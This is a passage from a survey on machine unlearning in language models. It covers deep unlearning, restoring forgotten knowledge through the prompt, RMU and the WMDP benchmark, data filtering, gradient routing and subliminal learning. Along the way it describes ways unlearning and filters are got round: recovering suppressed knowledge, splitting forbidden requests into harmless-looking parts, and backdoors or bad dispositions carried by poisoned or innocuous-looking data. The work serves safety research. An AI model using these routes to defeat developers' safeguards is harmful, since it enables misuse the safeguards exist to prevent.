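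Another approach is to list what the model should keep. *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that language models should know only what they need to. The developer of a tax adviser could keep tax law, arithmetic and ordinary language and discard the rest, without having to define a chemical weapon. Bogen and colleagues remark that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but narrowing a model reduces its generality, which is much of the reason people want these models. The approach also helps little with a chemistry tutor, which has to keep its knowledge of chemistry.

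### Documents that serve legitimate work

Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Removing all of that information to prevent such use would also make the model useless to students, teachers and many others. In cybersecurity, a detailed description of a software flaw helps both the engineer who repairs it and the criminal who exploits it.

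The difficulty would remain even if the developer had found every document and everyone agreed where the subject ended. Whether the knowledge does harm depends on who uses it and for what, and the developer cannot determine that from a document's text. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that proposes molecules for new drugs. It is useful partly because it lowers the expertise that drug discovery requires. Nobody can tell from the model alone whether a proposed molecule is safe for people, so drug companies run laboratory experiments and trials.

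Removing knowledge from a model affects every user, since they all share one set of parameters. If a developer removes knowledge of software flaws, security engineers lose access to it along with criminals. Barez and colleagues suggest that unlearning should support access controls that depend on context. A developer could simply offer the full model to vetted professionals and an unlearned version to everyone else. Much of the protection would then depend on the vetting, and the developer would still have to decide what to remove from the public version.

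Removing dual-use knowledge can also weaken other safeguards. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in a new setting. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman probably has to learn what Spiderman looks like. The developer can confine that knowledge to the filter, but the system as a whole still contains it.

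The overlap may extend to the model's internal workings. Each layer of a language model represents text as a set of numbers. *RepSelect*, a 2026 paper on making unlearning harder to reverse, reports that the main directions in which these numbers vary for the forget set are heavily shared with harmless text, so disrupting them damages the model's general abilities. If this holds widely, even a developer who perfectly separated harmful documents from harmless ones might be unable to separate their effects inside the model.

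Poisoned data is easier in this respect because removing its influence should improve the model, whereas removing dual-use knowledge takes something from legitimate users even when the method works as intended. How much they lose varies a great deal between documents. Most users would lose nothing if a model forgot detailed instructions that only a few specialists need, but they would lose a lot if it forgot school chemistry. Deleting the specialised documents and keeping the basic ones is a possible compromise, but it is safe only if the model cannot work out the specialised knowledge from the basic documents.

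### Working out the missing facts

A deleted fact can be very easy to deduce. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an invented family. A developer makes a model forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model can still output that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Under the paper's rules for family relationships, anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the deleted one.

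Wu and colleagues define a stricter goal, deep unlearning. Let *K* be the set of facts the model has learned and *R* a set of rules for deducing facts from other facts. The deductive closure, Ω(*K*, *R*), contains every fact in *K* and everything that follows from them by applying the rules repeatedly. If a method removes the facts *U*, it has deeply unlearned the target *k* when

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

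To satisfy this in the example, the developer has to remove the target and at least one of the two supporting facts, assuming no other facts or rules lead to the target. Logically, it doesn't matter whether the model forgets who Wyatt's father is or who Camila's husband is. Either choice gives a minimal set, meaning that taking anything out of the set would make the target deducible again.

To score a method, Wu and colleagues find the minimal set that it came closest to removing and calculate the share it did remove:

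$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Here *U*<sup>*</sup> ranges over all the minimal sets. A method that removes only the target scores 1/2 in the example, because each minimal set contains two facts. The same method would get a perfect score on a test that contained only questions about Wyatt and Camila.

One test of unlearning uses 100 fictitious people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules for deducing some facts from others. For more than half of the facts, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would stop the target fact from being deduced. So even in a small invented world with every rule written down, there is often no single correct list of things to forget. Finding the minimal set that best matches what a method removed can be computationally intractable, so the test uses an approximation.

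They then tried four unlearning methods on four language models of up to about eight billion parameters. The methods could remove a single target fact with little other damage. When the goal was deep unlearning, they either left facts from which the target could be deduced or lost more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. The methods did better on the larger models. These results are from 2024, but the gap in testing seems to remain. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) says that two widely used benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, still overlook whether the target can be reconstructed from related knowledge. It describes deep unlearning as working backwards from a fact to the premises that support it. Nobody has a set of rules for chemistry complete enough to let a developer do this for a weapon.

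In the family example, the attacker makes the deduction. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can make such inferences itself during training. It opens with the question of whether a model could infer dangerous knowledge that a developer had censored, using hints scattered across the remaining documents. The experiments use harmless facts instead. In one, the researchers gave code names such as "City 50337" to five real cities and trained GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from known places, with about 5,000 examples per city. None of the known places was within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden city. The model could then often say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning.

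This falls well short of reconstructing a censored procedure, because the model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it, with thousands of examples pointing to the same answer. In a task closer to that worry, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function could often write down its definition, though they failed on some functions. The paper reports that the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models, and stronger in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5.

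A follow-up, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), trained models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots. GPT-4o could use these descriptions to infer which chatbot had produced certain example responses, though not for every behaviour tested. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. Developers have since released far more capable models, so the failures in both papers are weak evidence about what current systems would miss. Both papers also study inference that the model does not write down, and a model that can reason step by step in writing has another way to combine what it retains.

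Recombination is central to Barez and colleagues' case against relying on unlearning for safety. If a developer removes a specific method of attacking computer systems, the model might rebuild it from basic programming concepts. They also suggest that a model which has lost one dangerous route may develop another that is harder to detect, but they report no experiment of their own that shows this. Their general argument is stronger, because developers train these models to combine familiar facts to solve new problems.

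### Knowledge supplied again in the prompt

A user can also put the missing knowledge into the conversation. Language models can learn a task from a description or examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Shumailov and colleagues use the name "ununlearning" for the use of this ability to restore something a model has forgotten or never learned. If *M* is the original model, *M̂* the unlearned one and *X̂* the forbidden knowledge, the attacker looks for a prompt such that

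$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

They illustrate this with animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer makes it forget tigers completely, but the model still has the concept of a cat, and it still has "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras. If a user then writes that a "tiger" is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this by unlearning alone, the developer would also have to remove "striped", which would damage the model's answers about zebras.

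The argument applies even to exact unlearning. No method can remove knowledge of tigers more thoroughly than never training on them, and a model that never trained on them can still learn about them from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect filtering to have limits too, partly because the right decision about a query can depend on its context. Developers could instead teach the model that some knowledge is off limits, but an attacker might get around that by splitting a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless.

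*UnUnlearning* is a conceptual paper and does not measure how much information an attacker would have to supply. The amount matters because someone who can describe a weapon completely has little left to learn from the model. Bogen and colleagues describe a more worrying user, who has instructions from another source but does not understand them. This user can paste in the text and ask the model to explain the difficult parts. The explanation draws on the model's general understanding, which no plausible forget set would remove.

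None of this counts as a failure to meet the patient's request. If somebody pastes the medical record into a prompt, they already had it, and the model's answer does not show that the developer failed to remove it. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly exclude privacy from their argument.

### One safeguard among several

People who favour unlearning for safety can accept most of these points and still argue that unlearning only has to make misuse harder, alongside other safeguards. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Bogen and colleagues quote, says that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities". Roger's case for it is similarly limited. If the worry is that a model has memorised facts that would help someone build a bioweapon, removing those facts addresses it, even if other worries remain.

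*Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what AI models can do, develops this into a three-layer strategy in which developers control the training data, change the model's parameters or internal representations, and put guardrails around the deployed system. The paper recommends combining the layers because each fails in its own ways when used alone. Despite their doubts, Barez and colleagues also conclude that unlearning is one component of a broader safety framework.

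Suppose that a filter stops 90% of 1,000 harmful requests, and that unlearning makes the model useless for 70% of the 100 that get through. Then 30 requests succeed, compared with 100 if the filter worked alone. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. An attacker who disguises a request well enough to pass the filter may also be good at getting information out of an unlearned model, in which case unlearning adds less protection than in this example.

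The reply works best against the problem of scattered documents. Unlearning a forget set that covers most of the relevant material may still make a model much less helpful to a would-be attacker, even if the missed documents reduce the benefit. Gaps in the forget set matter more for a backdoor, which can keep working almost perfectly when a few hundred examples are missed.

It also partly answers the problems of recombination and reintroduction through the prompt. Assembling missing steps and knowing what to put in a prompt both take time and skill, so unlearning may stop people with little expertise even if it doesn't stop specialists. A filter can check for some of these attempts. But this protection depends on the user having to do the difficult part. As models get better at inference, they do more of that work, and the person with instructions they cannot follow already needs very little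 skill.

Other safeguards only partly solve the problem that harmful knowledge has no clear boundary. If the list of data to forget is too narrow, they may cover some of what it leaves out, so the developer can start with the clearest cases. But they can't restore what the model loses when the list is too broad. The developer also still needs some way to decide how much harder misuse must become to justify that loss.

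The reply does little to resolve the problem of dual use. A developer who relies on several safeguards can remove only specialised material and leave the rest to filters, so students and researchers lose less. But whatever the developer removes is still gone for every user of that model.

The reply also depends on the other safeguards staying in place. When a company publishes a model's parameters, as Meta has done with its Llama models, other people can run the model on their own computers. Bogen and colleagues point out that such a model cannot include system-level filters, so whoever builds a system with it has to add them. Someone who wants to misuse the model will leave them out, and the only protection left will be whatever the developer did to the training data and the parameters.

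## How forget sets for harmful knowledge are built and what the experiments show

Nobody can list every document that gives a language model dangerous knowledge, so researchers build forget sets from a sample. Some collect harmful answers and others collect papers on a sensitive subject, and both hope that the effect of unlearning the sample will extend to all the material it represents. Early results looked very good, but later work has found less favorable explanations for some of them. So far, the lack of dangerous knowledge has lasted best in models that never trained on the subject.

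### Bad answers in place of documents

The forget set in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) consists of harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The questions need not occur in the training data, and the answers need not come from the model, because the pairs only represent a general concept such as harmfulness. User reports and the developer's own testers can supply these pairs cheaply. The paper also does not use a retrained model as its standard. It aims to make the model's answers as different as possible from the harmful ones, regardless of what a retrained model would have said.

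Each training step combines three updates:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{forget}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{random}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{normal}}$$

The first term is gradient ascent, which makes the harmful answers less likely. The second trains the model to respond to harmful questions with unrelated answers taken from ordinary data. The third keeps the model's output probabilities on ordinary questions close to those of the original model. ε<sub>1</sub>, ε<sub>2</sub> and ε<sub>3</sub> are the weights of the three terms.

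After plain gradient ascent on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the share of answers that a classifier labeled harmful fell from 54% to 2% for questions in the forget set and from 51.5% to 1% for harmful questions outside it. Two smaller models gave similar results.

The models instead produced mostly blank space or nonsense. Yao and colleagues expected this because the forget set contains no examples of good answers, and they argue that a developer with few resources should stop harmful answers first. But a harmfulness score doesn't show whether a model has lost some knowledge or has stopped answering.

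The paper concludes from the new questions that the models forgot harmfulness as a concept. But the new harmful questions came from the same dataset as the forget set, while the ordinary questions came from a different one, so a model could do well just by learning to tell the two datasets apart. The paper itself warns that if the two sets differ in format, a model may learn to go by the format alone. In a separate experiment on false answers, it says that the model only has to learn which questions to respond to, and the same seems to apply to harmful questions.

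The loss on the forget set was also a poor guide to progress. In a trial of plain gradient ascent on the smallest model, the loss rose above 60 after about 200 batches, yet the model still gave harmful answers. The harmful answers stopped only after about 1,000 batches, by which time the model was also answering ordinary questions with nonsense. The second and third updates are meant to limit this damage.

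### The WMDP questions and their forget corpora

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) targets dangerous knowledge rather than bad answers. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They cost more than $200,000 to develop.

A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge, so the questions cover closely related material, such as earlier steps, neighbouring topics and individual components. Academics and consultants described how somebody might misuse a model in each field, then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any that an expert considered sensitive. It kept the 122 biology questions removed this way as a private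 test.

A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model that scores high isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

The forget corpora are separate from the questions. For biology, Li and colleagues collected research papers from the biomedical database PubMed. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for passages on offensive hacking. A language model rated each passage from 0 to 10, and they kept those that scored 9 or more. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

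Unlearning never uses the test questions for training, so Li and colleagues present the evaluation as a test of whether a method can remove a whole field of knowledge using limited samples. The test is easier for biology than this description suggests, because the forget corpus includes the papers from which the experts wrote the questions. A method that removed only the information in those papers could still do well.

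### What RMU does inside the model

Their method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next as the model processes a text. Let *h*<sub>θ</sub>(*t*) be the activations at a chosen layer for token *t* in the model being changed, and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) the activations in the original. RMU picks a random vector **u** of length one, keeps it fixed, and minimises

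$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

(The α in this formula is a weight, not the identified fraction.) The first term pulls the activations for dangerous text towards one meaningless point. The second penalises any change in the activations for harmless text.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and **u** was (0.6, 0.8). With *c* = 6.5, the value used for the smallest model tested, the target is (3.9, 5.2). If a sentence from a virology paper originally gives (0.2, 0.1), its squared distance from the target is 3.7² + 5.1², or 39.7, and training reduces that distance. A sentence about medieval history that also gives (0.2, 0.1) must keep those activations, so the model must learn to separate the two subjects at or before this layer. A real layer has thousands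 of activations, which makes the separation much easier.

The later layers cannot process such large activations properly, so the model's answer becomes incoherent. The direction of **u** doesn't matter. An earlier version of the method tried to steer the activations towards those of a novice, but the team found that it worked because it made the activations larger. RMU therefore works without finding and erasing individual facts. It changes the weights in only three layers, and the paper acknowledges that it may obfuscate knowledge more than it removes it.

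Li and colleagues collected general biology papers and ordinary programming material as the harmless text. RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles instead, because text close to the harmful subject tended to restore the knowledge being removed. As a result, the training gives the model no signal for distinguishing dangerous biology from ordinary biology.

### Scores before and after

The next table gives the results for Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. MMLU is a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench rates the quality of a model's conversation. Random guessing scores 25% on the first three tests in the table.

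| Model | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.1% | 63.7% | 44.0% | 7.33 |
| Gradient ascent method of Yao and colleagues | 44.7% | 59.5% | 39.5% | 1.00 |
| Scrub | 51.2% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 1.43 |
| SSD | 40.7% | 50.2% | 35.0% | 5.48 |
| RMU | 57.1% | 31.2% | 28.2% | 7.10 |

RMU did about as well on two larger models. Yi-34B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and Mixtral's from 74.8% to 34.0%, and neither model lost more than two points on MMLU.

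The method that had nearly eliminated harmful answers in 2023 hardly lowered the biology score here, and it ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Li and colleagues had to adapt the method from questions and answers to running text. Still, a method can evidently stop harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

Scrub and SSD also did poorly. Li and colleagues suggest that Scrub failed because it needs most of the relevant samples, as Goel and colleagues had found on images, and they say that RMU overcomes this problem. RMU does work with a partial list, but its task is easier in one respect. It only has to make the model fail, which any sufficiently broad disruption will do, whereas a repaired image classifier has to give the right answer on a poisoned stop sign.

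The loss of accuracy in subjects close to the target suggests that RMU's disruption is broad. On MMLU's virology questions, which test introductory knowledge, Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. On computer security, it fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. It lost only about five points on college biology and one on college computer science, so the damage is mostly limited to areas close to the target. But those areas include much of what a student nurse or a network administrator has to know.

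There is some evidence that the public questions are a good stand-in for more dangerous ones. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the 122 private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The same experts produced both sets from the same descriptions of misuse, so the result is weaker evidence about dangers those experts didn't think of.

### What a low score means

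O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) later found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the benchmark's biology questions right. A model can therefore get a respectable score without knowing much biology.

It also makes RMU's 31.2% look oddly low. A model that had lost only its knowledge of dangerous biology could still read a question and compare the options, so it might use clues like length to score well above the 25% expected from guessing. A score near chance may mean the model can no longer process the question at all. This would resemble the overshoot that membership inference can detect after a deletion request.

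O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the 1,273-question test. For the first, they removed every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing the model the options together.

Researchers have also found repeatedly that knowledge suppressed by methods like RMU can often be recovered.

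The original benchmark is still standard. *Distinguishable Deletion* (May 2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) both test their methods on Zephyr-7B and measure accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, scored 63.7% on the biology questions in the 2024 paper, while GPT-4 scored 82.2%. Even very good results on Zephyr therefore don't show how well a method would work on a model that knows much more.

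### The coreset effect

If a forget corpus only stands in for a subject, a method may not need all of it. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that a random 5% was enough. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that can be used in place of the whole.

The experiments used RMU and negative preference optimisation, a method that pushes the model away from its original behaviour on the forget documents. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.7% to 30.5% with the full biology corpus, and to 28.0% with a random 5% of it, averaged over five draws. MMLU accuracy was 57.5% with the full corpus and 56.7% with the 5% samples. The results for cybersecurity were just as close. Three selection methods more elaborate than random sampling did no better.

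RMU normally goes through the corpus once, but the small subsets needed more passes, and with 1% of the documents it took more than 70 to reach a similar result. Seventy passes through 1% of the corpus is about 70% as much training as one full pass. The result apparently depends a good deal on the amount of training and hardly at all on the variety of documents.

Pal and colleagues trace the effect to keywords. They had a language model pick out the words in each document most relevant to biosecurity, deleted everything else, and ran RMU on the remaining words. This achieved most of the original effect. They suggest that the documents in these corpora are so closely related that most are redundant, and that the effect might shrink considerably for documents with less in common.

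The earlier experiments on poisoned images showed that a few examples can be enough to find a backdoor. Here, a few documents are enough to suppress a subject. This gives some help to a developer with an incomplete list, who can make a model fail questions about dangerous virology without finding every paper on it. Gaps in the corpus also matter much less than they would for retraining.

But the same result is strong evidence that the unlearning is shallow. A random 5% of the papers can contain only a small part of the facts in 1,273 questions, so removing facts one by one can't explain why the model's score on those questions drops almost to the level of guessing. More likely, the model learned to recognise the subject, largely by its vocabulary, and to fail whenever it came up. The examples that Pal and colleagues print fit this reading. One begins with a passage from the forget corpus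 on the bacteria that doctors most often find in urine samples. Although this is ordinary medicine, the models unlearned with the full corpus, with 5% of it and with keywords alone all continue the passage with gibberish.

The paper is more favourable to the small subsets. When its team blended the parameters of a model unlearned on the full corpus with those of one unlearned on 5%, the blends performed about as well as either model, which suggests that the two had reached much the same solution. A deliberate attempt to recover the knowledge also worked about equally well on both. These results show that a small subset works about as well as the full corpus, but the unlearning could just as well be shallow in both cases. In some tests, models unlearned on the small subsets also regained the lost knowledge faster during later training on unrelated tasks than those unlearned on the full corpus.

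The effect also appeared on MUSE, where a model has to stop reciting text from Harry Potter books or BBC News articles. Unlearning a small part of the text reduced recitation of the whole. That might satisfy a publisher, but it makes little sense as a way of deleting particular passages, because the unlearned part did not include most of the passages that the model stopped reciting.

To test whether a model has lost the knowledge or is reacting to keywords, one could ask it about facts from the unused 95% in plain words, and also ask it harmless questions full of technical vocabulary. A model that had lost the knowledge would fail the first kind and answer the second, while a model that reacts to keywords would do the reverse.

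### Filtering before training

The retraining standard for a whole subject would be a model trained from scratch without any documents on that subject. O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, came close to building one. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data, and others on data from which a filter had removed text on dual-use biology.

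The filter works in two stages, because running a classifier on hundreds of millions of documents is expensive:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology corpus. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. More than 91% of documents pass at this point, and checking them takes only a simple text search.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates whether each document really contains the unwanted material. The team trained it on about 198,000 documents, including examples that experts had labelled.

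Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The stronger version skips the classifier and removes every document the word list catches, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weaker version uses the classifier in the final phase only and removes 5% of the documents there.

Removing one document in twelve to get rid of a few rare topics is a blunt way to handle the errors that any filter makes, but the team chose it because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing relevant ones. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge outside biology, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. However, the "no observed degradation" in the paper's abstract refers to abilities unrelated to the filtered topics, and the team left virology and medical genetics out of its measure of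 harmless biology because those subjects overlap too much with the target.

On the stricter test without visible options, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts activations in much the same way as RMU. Filtering was harder to undo than circuit breaking when the team tried to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the other methods could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

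This would be expected if the other methods hide knowledge and filtering keeps the model from learning it, because a model that has never learned a subject has to learn it from the beginning.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information given in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP corpus and asked each one with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. This result confirms what Shumailov and colleagues had argued from the example of the tiger. Circuit breaking did interfere with this use of the prompt, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood every attack.

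O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this weakness. It could give only vetted virologists access to a database of the missing papers, while everyone used the same filtered model.

They also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to make the models harder to teach. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that biological-sounding text taught the models to guess better on multiple-choice questions, which is another reason to be wary of such tests.

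Two features of the experiment limit its conclusions. First, the filter's word list, the test questions and the attempts to restore the knowledge all drew on the WMDP corpus. The filter was therefore well matched to the test, and it is less clear how much it missed elsewhere. Second, the models were weak. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one reached about 50% on the biology questions, less than Zephyr-7B's score. A more capable model might work out more of the missing material from what the filter leaves in.

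### Confining a subject to chosen weights

A filter, like any deletion list, can miss documents. The model then trains on them normally, and what it learns can end up anywhere in its parameters. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping the unwanted documents in the training data and controlling which parameters they update.

In gradient routing, the developer reserves some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject. Ordinary training lets every document change every parameter, but here documents labelled as being about that subject update only the reserved ones. After training, the developer deletes the reserved parameters, which should remove the knowledge.

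The method is attractive because it can also work on documents that nobody labelled. Once the reserved parameters have become good at handling the subject, the model tends to rely on them for other text on the same subject, so updates from unlabelled documents fall largely on them too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. If it works, developers with an incomplete list can still remove the influence of documents missing from it, which is the goal of corrective unlearning. REM, which adds neurons for corrupted examples, applies a similar idea to a model that has already finished training.

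*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter variant called selective gradient masking, with particular attention to wrong labels. One experiment tried to remove one language from a model trained on stories in two. Another tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, masking gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training after masking as after RMU.

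These are small models, and biology as a whole is a much larger and more distinct target than the few topics that worry biosecurity experts. Absorption could well be weaker for a narrow subject that shares most of its vocabulary with harmless medicine. The developer also has to decide which subjects to confine before training begins, so the method, like sharded training for deletion requests, can't help with an existing model.

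### Harm that does not show in the text

Word lists, classifiers and gradient masking all require someone to recognise the unwanted documents by reading at least some of them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which reading the documents doesn't help to identify the unwanted ones.

In one experiment, researchers gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. When the numbers came from a model trained to behave badly, the copy sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations,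 such as 666.

A careful reader could not have found a message about owls in the numbers, and the effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. Two copies of one model start from the same parameters, and training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its parameters in the direction the other's have already moved, whatever the outputs are about.

A content filter or a human inspector would pass every one of these documents, so a developer who wanted to exclude such data would need a record of which model wrote each document. This matters most for developers who train new models on text written by older ones, and when the target is a tendency to behave badly, as it was for Yao and colleagues. It matters less for knowledge of weapons, because the study transmitted preferences and dispositions and gives no reason to think that a list of numbers could teach a model a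 laboratory procedure.

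## Whether privacy, correction and harmful knowledge are one problem or three

Correcting a damaged model and removing harmful knowledge can both involve working from an incomplete sample. A developer may have found only 400 of 500 poisoned images, and a forget corpus of virology papers is only a sample of a subject that nobody has fully listed. Some researchers conclude that the two are the same kind of problem. Others group correction with privacy, because both concern particular training examples. A developer who picks the wrong group will judge the result by the wrong standard.

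### Dividing by purpose

Goel and colleagues separate correction from privacy by its purpose and by the incomplete forget set. They build on Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), who introduced Scrub in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* and argued there that "forgetting" has to mean something different in each application. They studied three:

- To remove a bias, the model should never give the labels recorded in the forget set, because those labels reflect behaviour nobody intended. Its error on the forget set should be as high as possible.
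- To resolve confusion caused by wrong labels, the developer puts the mislabelled examples in the forget set, and the model should stop mixing up the classes.
- To protect a user's privacy, the error on the forget set should be as high as a retrained model's and no higher, since an unusually high error would give the deletion away.

Scrub by itself raises the error on the forget set, which suits the first two. For privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues add a step called rewinding. The developer saves a copy of the model after each pass through the data, then measures the final model's error on held-out examples of the same kind as the forgotten ones. If the final model gets 60% of the forget set wrong but only 15% of the held-out examples, the developer goes back to the saved copy that got about 15% of the forget set wrong.

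One algorithm can therefore serve all three applications, with a different stopping point for privacy. That is some evidence for treating unlearning as one technical problem with several targets. But in all three, the developer starts with a full forget set. In the 2024 benchmark, Scrub did poorly on poisoned CIFAR-10 images when the forget set was incomplete, so knowing the application isn't enough to predict whether a method will work.

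### Dividing data from ability

Barez and colleagues distinguish removing data from controlling capabilities. Privacy involves removing data, because a request names identifiable examples. Help with weapons is a capability, which a model may rebuild from what it keeps. They discuss poisoned data under the prevention of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Unlearning can help when a weakness came from poisoned examples, but not when it comes from something the model needs to work. On this view, correction belongs with privacy if the fault comes from the data.

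Yoon, Jun and No (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* and want to base the terminology on it. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for dataset-defined deletion, in which the developer has an exact forget set and aims for the model that retraining without it would produce. They contrast this with policy-defined behaviour control. If a developer wants a model that doesn't help with bombs, someone has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well, and the training data doesn't determine the answer. By this definition, WMDP measures capability suppression, and RMU obfuscates knowledge without unlearning it.

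They put poisoning on the deletion side, although a backdoor is a learned behaviour rather than a memorised passage. They call such effects derived capabilities. Their main example is a model trained without permission on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. Making it refuse the original problems would not be enough. If a model retrained without that reasoning is worse at mathematics in general, the unlearned model has to be worse too. This loss of ability is a by-product of deletion, whereas with dangerous knowledge it is the aim.

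Yoon and colleagues discuss poisoning only when the forget set contains all the poisoned data. If only 400 of 500 poisoned images are found, a model retrained on the remaining data, including the 100 that were missed, keeps the backdoor. By their definition, a perfectly unlearned model would keep it too. Removing the backdoor would therefore need another name, and none of their alternatives (suppression, obfuscation, editing, refusal and inference-time intervention) fits well.

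At least one technical paper has adopted their distinction. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), on exact deletion from billion-parameter language models, cites it in a later revision and reports tests of the model's behaviour without attributing the results to the deletion. Showing that the deletion caused them would require matched controls.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues instead distinguish untraining from unlearning. They base this on the difference between training, which fits a model to a finite set of examples, and learning, which means doing well on the wider distribution the examples came from. Untraining reverses the effect of the examples listed for removal. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes what the model learned from the whole subdistribution those examples represent, such as every image with a yellow square.

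Let *B* be a behaviour or concept, and let *S*<sup>full</sup> be all the examples in *D* that show it. The forget set *S* contains some representative ones, so *S* ⊆ *S*<sup>full</sup>. Both kinds of algorithm receive the same inputs but aim at different models:

$$\text{Untraining:}\quad U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S)$$

$$\text{Unlearning:}\quad U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

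The sign ≈ means that the two distributions of models are indistinguishable, in the (ε, δ) sense or another. Triantafillou and colleagues leave that choice open and call their definition of unlearning a sketch.

A training set of simple shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The original model classifies every shape correctly, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets both circles right, because several other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because there are fewer other stars to learn from. After unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still gets all the other shapes right.

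Untraining examples that the model has not memorised should change it very little. In the extreme case of a model trained with differential privacy, no single example can affect the model much, so untraining one example requires no change, but unlearning the concept behind it could require a large change.

Untraining and unlearning have the same goal when the list is complete. If *S* = *S*<sup>full</sup>, then *D∖S* and *D∖S*<sup>full</sup> are the same dataset, so retraining gives the same reference model. In corrective unlearning, *S*<sup>full</sup> is the manipulated set *M*, and a complete list means α = 1. If only 400 of the 500 yellow-square images are found, the reference model for untraining is trained on 49,600 images, 100 of them poisoned, while the one for unlearning is trained on only the 49,500 clean images.

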